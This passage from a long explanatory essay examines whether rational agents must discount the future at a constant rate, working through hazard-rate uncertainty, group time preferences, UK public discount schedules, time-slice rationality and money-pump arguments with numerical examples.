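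Koopmans did not claim that the axioms were realistic. Frederick and colleagues quote him admitting that he saw no clear reason why goods consumed in different periods should not affect each other's value. For Schwarz's occasional wine drinker, what is consumed in one period does affect the value of what is consumed in another.

### A constant risk of death and a constant interest rate

Two more practical arguments lead to a constant rate without assuming that the agent cares less about later events for their own sake.

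The first argument starts from the risk of dying. Suppose a person has a known 2% chance of dying each year, whatever her age, and gets nothing from events after her death. Her chance of being alive in n years is 0.98ⁿ, so a pleasure ten years away is worth about 82% of the same pleasure now. If she survives those ten years, a pleasure ten years further on is again worth 82% of a present one. The weight she gives to future pleasures therefore falls at a constant rate with delay, and her plans are consistent.

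People connected mortality with impatience long before Samuelson. According to Frederick and colleagues, the economist John Rae wrote in 1834 that sailors and soldiers spend freely, and that people who are extravagant in unhealthy climates live economically once they move to healthy parts of Europe.

But the risk of dying rises with age. If it is 0.2% a year at 40 and 5% a year at 80, then at both ages the person thinks that postponing a pleasure from 80 to 81 reduces its value to her by 5%. She keeps to her plans, but her weights depend on her age rather than on the delay, so they are fixed-date weights with a changing rate. The argument therefore supports a constant rate only where the risk is constant and known to her (the next section covers unknown risks). It also applies only to events that she has to be alive to enjoy, which may not include her children's education.

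The second argument starts from the interest rate. If a bank pays 5% a year, $100 becomes $105 after one year and $110.25 after two, so $100 due in two years is worth 100/1.05² = $90.70 today. According to Frederick and colleagues, economists adopted Samuelson's model so quickly partly because it resembles compound interest.

But the interest rate determines how to compare payments of money, not how much to care about later utility. Someone who doesn't discount utility should still take $100 now over $104 in a year, because the $100 will grow to $105 in the bank. Someone extremely impatient should take $106 in a year over $100 now if he can borrow at 5%, because he can borrow $100, spend it at once and have $1 left after repaying the loan. They value the payments in the same way, although they weigh the future very differently. Market rates can also change over time. If the bank will pay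 5% until 2030 and 2% afterwards, the right weights for money depend on the calendar year, like those in the previous section's schedule.

### Callender's objections and the replies

Samuelson, who had called his assumptions arbitrary, also "disavowed" any connection between his model and welfare. His contemporary Frank Ramsey also worked with a constant rate but thought it ethically indefensible to discount later utility. Their doubts don't refute the arguments above, most of which economists and philosophers developed later. Callender challenges those later arguments in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*. He first builds what he considers the best case for the constant rate, which defends consistency by the threat of exploitation and time invariance by the idea that caring about a date as such is arbitrary. He then argues against both parts of that case.

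He doubts that being open to exploitation makes someone irrational. A constant-rate agent might have 1, 0.5 and 0.25 as its first three weights, while a second agent has 1, 0.5 and 0.24. By the method of the previous section, the second agent will reverse its choice between rewards at adjacent dates only if the smaller, earlier reward is between 48% and 50% of the larger one. To profit from this, a trader would have to know the agent's weights and offer rewards in that narrow range. An agent with good reason to think it will never meet such a trader seems to lose nothing by having these weights.

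A defender of constant-rate discounting can drop the trader from the argument and still keep the objection. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, citing the philosopher Grüne-Yanoff, identifies the real worry as preferences that flip merely because time has passed. This reply is fair, but it weakens the complaint. The regret bound in the previous section suggests that an agent whose weights are nearly consistent will lose little, with or without a trader.

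Callender also points out that people change. If someone bought a bright orange car because she had wanted one ten years ago, we would think her strange rather than rational. The philosopher Brian Hedden considered, but rejected, the reply that only a person's ultimate preferences need to stay the same. On this view, someone who switches from coffee to chocolate ice cream may always have wanted whichever flavour she enjoys most. Callender answers that this makes the norm untestable, because one can redescribe any change of mind this way.

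Callender objects to time invariance on the grounds that dates do matter, since people have birthdays, grow old and expect to die. The usual reply is that these are reasons to care about what happens on a date, not about the date itself, and that neutrality concerns only "pure" time preference. Callender concedes that the distinction makes sense but thinks it has no useful application. Moving the whole world forward a year, including birthdays, only renames the years, and nobody's preferences should depend on that. Removing ageing instead gives us a world so unlike ours that its inhabitants' preferences tell us little about our own.

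The philosopher Katie Steele has a simpler answer, which *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* accepts. Champagne on one's birthday is a different good from champagne on another day, so its special value belongs in the utility u, not in the discount weight. This keeps the weights time-invariant. But once we have moved birthdays, ageing, risk and interest out of the discount weight, the constant rate applies only to what is left, which may be nothing for some people.

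Callender expects defenders of constant-rate discounting to fall back on cases where little changes. Someone who sets an alarm in the evening will be almost the same person in the morning, so it makes sense for her to want her plan to hold. He accepts such cases but thinks they are rare. He adds that researchers who call people's choices irrational by this standard would first have to rule out every other influence on those choices, which they cannot do.

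### One person today or 168 in a century

A constant-rate agent may care a great deal about the future or hardly at all. Callender describes an agent with a steep rate who keeps to its plan perfectly, even though it spends a fortune in one weekend and wakes on Monday among empty bottles and unpaid bills.

An online essay against discounting shows how much even a moderate rate can imply. At 5% a year, it is worth saving one person from torture today at the cost of 168 people being tortured a century later. The essay multiplies the weight by 0.95 each year, and 1/0.95¹⁰⁰ is 168.9. (With Samuelson's formula, which divides by 1.05 each year, the figure is 131.5.)

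Most people will find this monstrous, but the agent in the example is perfectly consistent. A comparison with other weights separates the two issues:

| Weights | People tortured in a century who count as much as one today | Consistent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplied by 0.95 a year | 168.9 | Yes |
| Multiplied by 0.99 a year | 2.7 | Yes |
| No discounting | 1 | Yes |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + 0.05 × delay in years) | 6 | No |

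The hyperbolic agent breaks its plans, but it gives the people of the next century 28 times as much weight as the first agent does. The example is therefore an objection to the 5% rate rather than to consistency, and a defender of constant-rate discounting can respond by choosing a lower rate. But a lower rate only postpones the problem. At 0.1% a year, one person today still outweighs 168 people about 5,100 years from now, because any positive constant rate compounds without limit. To avoid this, the agent must either stop discounting or use weights that level off, which means giving up the constant rate.

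The essay also applies the rate to the past. If the weight falls by 5% for each year into the future, the same formula makes it grow for each year into the past. In 2008, when the essay appeared, saving the philosopher Giordano Bruno from the stake in 1600 would have been worth burning more than 1.2 billion people alive. A defender can reply that the sum V(τ) starts at the present and so excludes past events. But an agent that stops caring about an event as soon as it is over is not neutral about which moment is present. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* suggests limiting the neutrality principle to future events, which protects the argument but makes it less general.

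That argument allows a positive rate, since both kinds of neutrality let the length of a wait matter. The paper therefore considers a stricter principle, on which someone who prefers a red car to a blue one must prefer it even if the blue car would arrive today and the red one in a hundred years. Only a rate of zero satisfies this for every pair of goods, because at any positive rate a long enough wait would outweigh a small enough difference in value. But economists usually follow Hume in holding that a preference cannot be irrational on its own, only inconsistent with other preferences. On that view, a person who discounts at 5% has made no mistake. The paper suggests that calling it a mistake would probably require giving up Hume's view.

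## The case for attaching weights to fixed dates

The argument for a constant discount rate assumes that an event's weight depends on how far away it is when the agent evaluates it. A defender of fixed-date weights sees no reason why it should. On this view, an agent ranks whole histories, each of which includes everything that happens from the first date to the last. A history that includes champagne on September 26 is the same history whether she ranks it in August or in September. The date of the ranking isn't part of what she is ranking, so it can't make the history better or worse.

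An agent with a single ranking of histories keeps to its plans. As time passes, some histories stop being possible, and the agent picks the best of those that remain. If the planned history is still possible, it is still the best, because removing other histories doesn't change the order of the rest. When outcomes depend on chance, the same argument applies to complete policies if the agent updates its probabilities correctly.

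The argument holds however event times are weighted. Equal weights are the easiest case to defend, because they don't require explaining why one date matters more than another.

Ranking whole histories also accommodates someone who wants more good years than bad ones in her life, a preference that a weighted sum of future utilities leaves out. Her ranking includes the years she has already lived, so she has to remember them to apply it.

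In an online argument about discounting, one writer defended the constant rate on the grounds that every alternative is provably inconsistent. A commenter replied that the proof applies only to agents with sliding weights, meaning those that keep re-indexing time to the present. Other agents could use a schedule less tied to the present, or value something other than a weighted sum of rewards. The commenter also suggested that preferences are information about how desirable events are, and that it shouldn't matter when the agent learned this or had to act on it. The commenter called the restricted agents reinforcement learners, which is too narrow, since Strotz proved his result for an ordinary consumer. The reply is otherwise correct, and Lattimore and Hutter's theorem confirms it.

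Consistency is easy to achieve when weights are attached to fixed dates. A person who gives 2030 twice the weight of 2031 will keep to her plans, but we may still want to know why she gives 2031 less weight. One reasonable answer is that she might not be alive then.

### An unknown risk of losing the reward

In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin describe a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may eat them first. The hazard rate, λ, is the chance per day that the crows arrive, given that they haven't come yet. If λ is constant and the bird knows its value, the berries survive until day t with probability e^(−λt). A bird that discounts only for this risk uses a constant rate.

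Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, asked what happens when the hazard rate is constant but unknown. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, set out his derivation. The agent starts with a prior, a probability for each possible hazard rate before any evidence comes in. Sozou's prior has density (1/k) × e^(−λ/k), so low hazards are likelier than high ones and the average hazard is k. To get the overall chance of survival, the agent averages e^(−λt) over this prior, integrating over all λ from 0 upward:

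S(t) = ∫ (1/k) × e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

Averaging over the possible hazard rates gives the hyperbolic curve, although each rate alone gives a constant-rate curve. If the hazard is high, the reward will probably disappear early. A reward that lasts a long time therefore probably has a low hazard, so waiting another day adds less risk. Fedus and colleagues illustrate this with a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the $1 million. If the dates were 365 and 366 days away, many would wait for the larger sum, since a stranger who would still honor the offer after 365 days would probably honor it a day later.

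Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, generalize Sozou's prior to the family of gamma distributions and get the weights (1 + mean hazard × t/n)^(−n). With n = 1 this is Sozou's curve. As n grows, the agent becomes surer of the hazard rate, and the curve approaches constant-rate discounting.

Now suppose that the agent reaches date τ and the reward is still there. It should update on that fact. By the rule for conditional probability, the chance that the reward lasts until t, given that it has lasted until τ, is S(t)/S(τ). Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, use this ratio as the discount weight at every later date. For Sozou's curve it is

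D(τ,t) = (1 + kτ)/(1 + kt).

The top depends only on evaluation time and the bottom only on event time, so these are fixed-date weights and the agent is consistent.

The agent that chose between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday shows the difference. If k is 1 per day and we count time from Monday, the agent's weights on Monday are the same as in the first section.

| Evaluation | Weight on Tuesday | Weight on Wednesday | 16 on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday |
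| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 | 8 | 10 |
| Tuesday, restarting the curve | 1 | 1/2 | 16 | 15 |
| Tuesday, after updating | 1 | 2/3 | 16 | 20 |

The agent that restarts its curve takes the 16, while the agent that updates its hazard estimate waits, as planned. The updating agent's curve is still hyperbolic on each day, with weight 1/(1 + k′ × delay), where k′ = k/(1 + kτ) is its latest estimate of the hazard and τ is the number of days since Monday. With k = 1, the estimate falls from 1 on Monday to 1/2 on Tuesday and 1/3 on Wednesday. An agent that kept using k = 1 would ignore the evidence that the reward had survived.

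Anyone who questions this agent on a single day will therefore see a hyperbolic discounter. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that "hyperbolic discounting" has two meanings. Sozou used it for a failure of stationarity, while other researchers use it for a failure of time consistency. Their example of time inconsistency is a person who is offered, in February, a choice between seven hours of tax work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. She picks April 1, but when that day comes she wants to postpone.

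Sozou's model can't explain her behavior. Dasgupta and Maskin go further and claim that it predicts the opposite. They argue that her estimate of the hazard falls as April approaches, so she should become even more resolved not to postpone. The formula doesn't support that. In February she already allowed for what she would have learned by April 1, so the ratio between the two dates' weights never changes. In the table, the advantage of waiting grows from 2 to 4 between Monday and Tuesday only because every value doubles.

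Their own explanation of such reversals relies on uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. The blackbird can watch only one bush, and it chooses a blackberry bush over the raspberries because blackberries are a bigger meal and might ripen early. As days pass and the blackberries don't ripen, the chance of early ripening shrinks, and the bird may do better to switch to the raspberries. A bird that switches for this reason hasn't broken a plan, since its plan from the start could have been "switch if nothing has ripened by Thursday".

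Halevy's *Diminishing Impatience* (2005), which predates the paper on the three conditions, generalises Sozou's result. He describes Sozou's agent as showing diminishing impatience "but time consistent choice", then adds discounting for delay itself to discounting for the risk of death. An agent that updates correctly is consistent exactly when it discounts for delay itself at a constant rate, whatever form the risk takes. The agent's impatience diminishes with delay exactly when the hazard falls over time.

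A falling hazard seems wrong for human mortality, because the risk of dying rises with age after childhood. Halevy answers that people don't know how frail they are. Each year a person survives is evidence that she is robust, and if this evidence outweighs the effect of ageing, her estimate of the hazard falls. He also has in mind other risks, such as broken promises. The size of discount rates is harder to explain. According to Tannira and Bettencourt, mortality alone predicts rates 10 to 100 times smaller than those researchers observe in people and animals. So an unknown risk of death could explain the shape of the curve, but probably not most of the discounting.

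The updating agent also has to know how long the reward has lasted, unless the hazard is known and constant. In that case, the chance of surviving another day is the same however many days have passed. Schultheis and colleagues note that no other survival curve has this property, so under any other curve the agent's best policy depends on the time elapsed, and an agent using fixed-date weights with a changing rate has to keep track of it.

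### Members who discount at different rates

The same averaging appears when a group has to make one decision and its members differ in patience. Suppose two people share everything they consume, and the group's decision gives them equal weight. One multiplies utility by 0.9 for each period of delay and the other by 0.5. They can have 10 at time 1 or 14 at time 2, and utility equals the amount.

At time 0 the average weight on time 1 is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7, so the 10 is worth 7. The average weight on time 2 is (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53, so the 14 is worth 7.42, and they plan to wait. When they average again at time 1, the 10 is worth 10 and the 14 is worth 14 × 0.7 = 9.8, so they take the 10, although neither one's own preference has changed.

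The group could keep to its plan by fixing the average at time 0. Its weights would then stay at 0.7 on time 1 and 0.53 on time 2, and dividing both by 0.7 gives the weights relative to time 1.

| When they decide | How they count the two members | 10 at time 1 | 14 at time 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time 0 | Equally | 7 | 7.42 |
| Time 1 | Equally again | 10 | 9.8 |
| Time 1 | By the weights set at time 0 | 10 | 10.6 |

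Jackson and Yariv, in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, present the reversal as unavoidable. They prove that if members' time preferences differ at all, every Pareto efficient, non-dictatorial method of combining their utilities is time inconsistent. A Pareto efficient method never passes over an option that would make someone better off and nobody worse off, and a dictatorial method follows a single member. According to the abstract published in 2015, decisions by voting are also intransitive, so a group may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

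Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, dispute the claim that the group's preferences must be time inconsistent. Jackson and Yariv's proof shows that these preferences can't be stationary. By Halevy's result on the three conditions, non-stationary preferences can still be time consistent if they are not time invariant. The conflict with consistency therefore depends on time invariance, which Jackson and Yariv assume, mostly without stating it.

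Millner and Heal then work out which groups are consistent. Let w_i(τ) be the share of influence that member i has at τ, and β_i the factor by which she multiplies utility for each further period. Seen from τ, her utility in the next period counts with weight w_i(τ) × β_i. If the group is to rank the future in the same way when that period arrives, her share must then be in proportion to this number. Over τ periods it becomes proportional to

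w_i(0) × β_i^τ.

In the example, the shares at time 1 are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.5, so the patient member gets 64% and the impatient one 36%. If the group keeps the shares equal instead, it is time invariant but breaks its plans. A group can be time invariant and keep to its plans only if all its members discount at the same rate.

This is the formula for updating on survival, with members in place of hazard rates. Sozou's agent assigns less probability to high hazard rates the longer the reward survives, and the group gives less weight to members with steep discount rates as time passes. But the reward's survival is evidence about the hazard rate, whereas nothing that happened between time 0 and time 1 was evidence that the patient member was right.

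Millner and Heal justify the shift differently, by showing that it is equivalent to keeping each member's share constant and counting her utility over her whole life from time 0, discounted back to time 0. On this view, nobody loses influence. The impatient member cared most about the early periods, and the original plan gave that concern its full share.

They illustrate this with twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. A planner gives each of them half. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of hers on a wild life and Bertha has saved. A time-invariant planner looks only forward, so it gives Ada some of Bertha's savings to make their holdings equal again, and Ada spends that too. Most people would probably object that Ada has already had her share, and a planner who counts from the date of the inheritance agrees.

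The evidence that people planning for real groups are time inconsistent is weaker than it may seem. In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiment, people chose for groups whose members had different discount factors. Three-quarters of these planners showed a present bias, meaning extra impatience when the earlier date is immediate, and fewer than 2% counted as time consistent. But Millner and Heal note that the planners made only one-off choices. In one pair of options, the group could have 105 at once or 160 a period later. Another pair offered the same sums with both dates a period further off. Treating the two pairs differently violates stationarity, and any planner who takes account of members with different discount factors will do this. To test time consistency, the experimenter would have to give the group its first-period outcome and then ask the planner to choose again.

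Millner and Heal find more support in Adams and colleagues' study of household spending. Adams and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that households are both time consistent and time invariant, but found that shares shifting in the way described above could explain much of the households' behaviour.

### Public discount schedules

Webb reports that for public projects the UK, under Treasury guidance dated 2026, applies 3.5% to delays of up to 30 years, 3% to delays of 31 to 75 years and 2.5% to longer ones. He gives the US rate as a constant 2%, from guidance the Office of Management and Budget issued in 2023. Any constant rate keeps plans consistent, so the exact US figure doesn't matter here.

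The UK rates depend on delay and they change, so by Strotz's result they must break some plan. Suppose that in 2026 officials choose between a project that yields 100 in 2066 and one that yields 103.2 in 2067. The extra year is the 41st, which they discount at 3%. Waiting pays, because 103.2 is more than 103. In 2041 the same officials, or their successors, look at the choice again. The extra year is now only the 26th, so they discount it at 3.5%, and 103.2 is less than 103.5. They switch to the earlier project. (They would have switched at any time from 2037, when the extra year became the 30th.)

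Officials could keep the declining rates and avoid the reversal by tying the rates to the calendar, with 3.5% up to 2056, 3% from then to 2101 and 2.5% afterwards. The table gives both projects' values under each schedule.

| Schedule | 2026: 100 in 2066 | 2026: 103.2 in 2067 | 2041: 100 in 2066 | 2041: 103.2 in 2067 | Keeps its plan? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK rates by delay | 26.51 | 26.56 | 42.31 | 42.19 | No |
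| UK rates tied to 2026 | 26.51 | 26.56 | 44.41 | 44.50 | Yes |
| Constant 2% | 45.29 | 45.82 | 60.95 | 61.67 | Yes |

Whether the calendar version makes sense depends on why the rates decline. One possible reason is slower economic growth. Tannira and Bettencourt note that the rate used in policy differs from the pure rate of time preference because it also includes a term for growing consumption, since an extra pound does less for people who are already richer. If officials expect growth to slow after 2056, the lower rate belongs to those years and should stay attached to them as they approach.

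Another reason is uncertainty about the right rate. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that someone who is unsure which constant rate to use should discount the very distant future at the lowest of the candidates. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (2017) states this result and extends it to hyperbolic discounters, who should use the harmonic mean of the candidate rates. The reasoning for constant rates resembles Sozou's. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the average weight falls by about 3% in the first year. By the hundredth year, the 5% rate contributes almost nothing to the average weight, which then falls by about 1.1% a year.

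Halevy remarks that Weitzman's framework, unlike Sozou's, leads to inconsistent choices. A person's survival to 2041 is evidence about her risk of dying, but an official's still being in her job then is not evidence that 1% was the right rate. If the official gives the two rates equal chances again, she restarts the averaging and will reverse some of her choices, like the group that counts its members equally at each date.

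Some uncertainty does resolve. If the candidates are forecasts of market interest rates, officials will know more about them by 2041, and the schedule they use then should depend on what they have learned. This kind of learning can't produce a declining schedule that restarts unchanged whatever has happened. If every outcome led to the same schedule in 2041, the weights would have to pass the multiplication test from the second section. The UK rates fail that test because today's weight on 2067 is 0.257, while multiplying today's weight on 2041 by the weight the restarted schedule would then put on 2067 gives 0.244. Uncertainty about future rates can therefore justify a declining schedule today, but not restarting it at each appraisal.

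### Where to start counting

Fixed-date weights with a changing rate need a date to count from, and a critic may ask why it should be 2026. The choice of starting date can change which option an agent prefers. Suppose two agents use the weights 1/(1 + t), where t is the number of days since each agent came into existence. One began this Monday and the other a week earlier. They are offered 25 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. To the younger agent these are worth 12.5 and 10, so it prefers the 25. To the older one they are worth 2.8 and 3, so it prefers to wait. Each will keep to its own plans, but they disagree even though they follow the same rule and know the same facts. Two agents with the same constant rate, or with equal weights on all dates, would never disagree in this way.

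Disagreement between agents is less serious than a broken plan. If the younger agent holds the claim to 30 and the older one holds the claim to 25, they can swap, and each is better off by its own valuation. The disagreement becomes serious when the agents are meant to carry on one project, as successive governments are. They can settle it by sharing a starting date, but someone still has to choose that date.

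In some cases the facts determine the starting date. If the weights come from an unknown hazard, they should depend on how long the reward has been exposed to the risk, not on the agent's age. A blackbird that arrives a week late but learns that the berries have survived that week should use the same weights as a bird with the same prior that has watched from the start. For the twins, the day of the inheritance is a natural starting date. A person who uses a declining curve only because they like its shape has no such date.

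Later generations have a stronger complaint than Ada. Millner and Heal imagine a country that discovers an oil deposit large enough to last for generations. In each generation, some citizens want to save most of it for later generations and others don't. A welfare function that adds up the lifetime utilities of everyone, past, present and future, would be time consistent, but the living would have to discard their own opinions about how much their descendants matter. Millner and Heal predict, but do not defend, that the living would average those opinions afresh, so each generation would revise the last one's plan.

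A schedule tied to 2026 would also favour the people who wrote it. They would discount their own next 30 years at 3.5%, while the officials of 2060 would have to discount theirs at 3%. One online commenter suspected that people would, if they could, commit the world to a policy that favours the current generation and is much more patient afterwards. The officials of 2060 would have no grounds for complaint if growth really will be slower after 2056, but without some such reason they might fairly ask why an earlier generation could use a higher rate.

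An agent that really does rank whole histories still accepts in 2041 the weights it had in 2026, so following the old schedule never conflicts with its current preferences. A conflict arises for an agent whose weights in fact shift with the time of evaluation, and which avoids broken plans by attaching its current discount curve to fixed dates. Its later self has to follow that curve even though it would have weighed things differently. The whole-history argument gives no reason to favor the earlier curve, because it starts from the premise that the date of an evaluation gives that evaluation no special standing.

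## The case for letting each moment judge by its own weights

An agent with sliding weights can choose by Monday's weights on Monday and by Tuesday's weights on Tuesday, which is simpler than attaching its first discount curve to fixed dates. It will then break some of its plans. Defenders of this approach accept that because, in their view, an agent doesn't have to keep a plan it no longer favours.

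### Reasons that belong to a moment

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the idea a general form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On his present-aim theory, it is rational for a person to pursue only what she wants at the time she acts. In *Rationality and Time Bias* (2025), Podgorski formulates a weaker principle, that a person may favour the goals she has now over goals she doesn't yet have.

On either version, the agent from the first section can be right to hope on Monday that it will wait for Wednesday's 30, and also right to take the 16 on Tuesday.

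The theory doesn't favour these weights over any others. Someone who now wants her whole life to be pleasant has a present aim that gives every later year equal weight. The theory only rules out judging today's choice by the weights she had on another date.

Brian Hedden reaches a similar conclusion from his theory of time-slice rationality, according to which every rational requirement applies to a person at a single time. Podgorski sets out two arguments for it. The first starts from the common view that rationality depends on a person's perspective, so two people with exactly the same beliefs and desires are equally rational. Hedden thinks the relevant perspective is the present one. An agent's desires on Monday lie outside its perspective on Tuesday, just as a neighbour's desires do.

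The second argument uses an imaginary machine that scans a person's body, destroys it and builds a duplicate elsewhere. Philosophers disagree about whether the person survives. Suppose the person who leaves has a different discount curve from the person who entered. If rationality required people to keep the same discount curve for life, we would have to settle whether they are the same person before we could say whether the change was irrational. Hedden thinks we can judge the rationality of each without settling that question.

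An online commenter objected that this defence would also excuse circular preferences. Someone who prefers paper to rock, scissors to paper and rock to scissors will pay to trade round the circle for ever, and most people call that irrational. But the trades happen at different times, so if a different agent makes each one, no agent is at fault. The person defending the time-slice view replied that circular preferences conflict at a single moment. This seems right, because time-slice rationality still requires a person's preferences to fit together at any one time. It drops only the requirements that compare one time with another.

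Miller and Yampolskiy note that an agent with inconsistent plans can meet economists' usual definition of rationality. The agent must choose what it most prefers, and its preferences must be complete (it can compare any two options), reflexive (it ranks each option at least as high as itself) and transitive (if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C). The 16-or-30 agent meets this definition on Monday and again on Tuesday. Miller and Yampolskiy compare the agent on those two days to two people who disagree, neither of whom has to be irrational.

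This is only weak support, because the definition applies to one ranking at a time, and two rankings could each satisfy it even if there were a fault in how they fit together. Miller and Yampolskiy also deny that the agent can be content with what it will do later. We gave the agent weights for Monday that make Tuesday's choice unacceptable, so on Monday it has a reason to interfere with that choice, as the next section explains.

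### Is a later self like a stranger?

The comparison with other people can also explain why an agent might discount at all. Rizzo and Whitman, in *Present Bias and Time Preference*, say that discounting the utility of one's distant future self is arguably no more irrational than discounting a stranger's. Parfit and others base this on psychological connections, such as shared memories, values and intentions. If these fade with time, a person has less reason to care about her later selves, and her weights shift as she moves forward in time.

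But the connections between a person's present and future selves need not weaken steadily with time. Podgorski imagines a hormonal disruption that changes his personality for a week and then wears off. His present self would then be more closely connected to his self in a month than to his self in three days.

As Arif Ahmed argues, even if each connection fades at a constant rate, their average won't if some fade faster than others. Suppose half of someone's connections lose 10% of their strength each year and the other half lose 50%. Her average weight is 0.7 after one year and 0.53 after two, the same as for the two-member group in the previous section, so it falls by 30% in the first year and 24% in the second. If she applies this curve afresh every year, she will break some of her plans.

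Podgorski also doubts that pain matters less when connections are weak. He imagines that Jekyll needs a painful operation and must also take a pill that removes his memories and changes his personality for a day. The operation takes one hour before the pill or two hours under its influence. Jekyll should surely choose the single hour, even though he is only weakly connected to the person who would suffer for two. The example casts doubt on one reason for sliding weights, but not on the present-aim theory, because Jekyll already wants to avoid pain whatever his personality will be.

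### Caring about later well-being

Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, show that caring more about the future can also lead an agent to break its plans. In their example, a person has won a trip to Hawaii in two weeks' time. Under constant-rate discounting, the trip will already add to her well-being next week, when it is a week away. If she ignores this today, she treats next week's self as if it didn't look ahead. If she instead values the trip today only through next week's well-being, she has no direct concern for the self who goes to Hawaii.

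Galperti and Strulovici propose that she cares directly about her well-being at every later date. Well-being on a date includes both what she enjoys then and her concern for what is still to come. Suppose that an agent gives the next day's well-being a weight of 1/2 and the following day's a weight of 1/4, and that nothing happens after Wednesday. Writing u for the utility of a day's events:

- Wednesday's well-being is u(Wed).
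- Tuesday's well-being is u(Tue) + 1/2 × u(Wed).
- Monday's well-being is u(Mon) + 1/2 × Tuesday's well-being + 1/4 × Wednesday's well-being.

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives u(Mon) + 1/2 × u(Tue) + 1/2 × u(Wed). Wednesday's utility enters Monday's sum twice, with a weight of 1/4 directly and another 1/4 through Tuesday's well-being.

This agent can choose between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday these are worth 8 and 15 to it, so it plans to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, so it takes the 16. It breaks its plan even though its concern for later well-being halves with each day of delay.

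Galperti and Strulovici prove that an agent whose preferences stay the same over time keeps to its plans only if it cares directly about the next period's well-being and no later one. An agent might rank two options equally on Tuesday, where one makes Tuesday worse and Wednesday better. If on Monday it also gives Wednesday's well-being direct weight, it strictly prefers that option. Without the direct weight of 1/4, Monday's weights would be 1, 1/2 and 1/4, which is constant-rate discounting. Galperti and Strulovici compare the consistent agent to grandparents who care about their grandchildren only because happy grandchildren make happy parents.

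The result also gives a new reading of quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a simple model of present bias that economists often use. It gives the present a weight of 1 and an event n periods away a weight of β × δⁿ, with β below 1. An agent that weighs its well-being n periods ahead by γ × αⁿ discounts utility in exactly this way, with

β = γ/(1 + γ) and δ = (1 + γ) × α.

From published estimates of β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, Galperti and Strulovici calculate γ = 2.33 and α = 0.285. Each period after the first, the weight that an agent with these values places on later utility falls by 5%, while the weight it places on later well-being falls by more than 70%.

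How far this defends broken plans depends on what well-being is. If Tuesday's well-being is a state of mind, such as satisfaction with what lies ahead, it makes sense for the agent to care on Monday about both that state and Wednesday's payment. If it is just a number that represents Tuesday's ranking, the agent is counting Wednesday's payment twice for no clear reason. Galperti and Strulovici say that well-being includes a "purely mental satisfaction" from the future, which fits the first reading better.

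### The money pump, trade by trade

The usual objection to sliding weights is the money pump from the third section, in which the 16-or-30 agent pays 1 on Monday to swap Tuesday's 16 for Wednesday's 30, then 0.50 on Tuesday to swap back. The table shows the value of each possible outcome under each day's weights. Tuesday's figures leave out Monday's fee.

| What the agent does | Value on Monday | Value on Tuesday |
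| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes no trade | 8 | 16 |
| Swaps on Monday only | 9 | 15 |
| Swaps on both days | 6.75 | 15.5 |

On Monday the agent compares 9 (10 for the later payment, minus the fee) with 8 and accepts the first trade. On Tuesday it compares 15.5 with 15 and accepts the second. It ends up in the last row, which is worse than the first row by its own weights on both days. As Podgorski notes about a similar case, this makes the objection stronger than the complaint that an impatient agent gives up larger rewards for smaller ones. To make that complaint, we have to judge the agent by someone else's weights.

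The agent accepted the first trade because it expected to keep the 30. If it had foreseen the second trade, it would have compared 6.75 with 8 and refused. So this pump works only on a naive agent.

But foresight doesn't protect the agent from every trader. Suppose it already holds the claim to 30, and a trader tells it on Monday that he will offer the 0.50 swap on Tuesday unless it pays him 1 now. The agent predicts that it would accept the swap. On Monday it values that outcome at 8 − 0.25 = 7.75 and keeping the 30 at 10, so it pays the 1. It then holds the same claim as before and is 1 poorer. It would have done better to refuse both offers, but on Monday it can't commit itself to refusing on Tuesday.

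The comment under *The Math of When to Self-Improve* that proposed the first section's rule of thumb left open whether inconsistency always allows a money pump. It does for naive agents who are willing to trade. If an agent prefers A to B now and will prefer B to A later, a trader can give it B, charge a small fee to swap B for A now, and charge another to swap back later. Lattimore and Hutter's proof gives a way to find such a pair of options whenever two rows of weights are not multiples of each other, though the fees may have to be tiny if the rows nearly match. An agent with foresight can escape some pumps but not necessarily all, as the example of the trader who charges 1 to stay away shows.

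No money pump works on an agent whose weights depend only on evaluation time, because those weights never change its ranking of options. The same is true of any weights of the form α(τ) × g(t). Suppose we multiply the utility of every payment and fee by g(t) and add up the results over all dates. Each trade the agent accepts raises this total, because α(τ) only changes the scale and no trade can alter past payments. A series of trades that returned the agent to its original claim, minus some fees, would lower the total (if the fees fall on dates with positive weight), so the agent must refuse at least one of the trades.

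A discount *rate* that depends on evaluation time alone can still expose an agent to a money pump. The agent in the second section that discounted at 10% in 2026 and at 2% in 2030 would pay up to about 2.5 in 2026 to swap 106 due in 2031 for 100 due in 2030. In 2030 it would pay up to about 3.9 to swap back.

### Who made the mistake?

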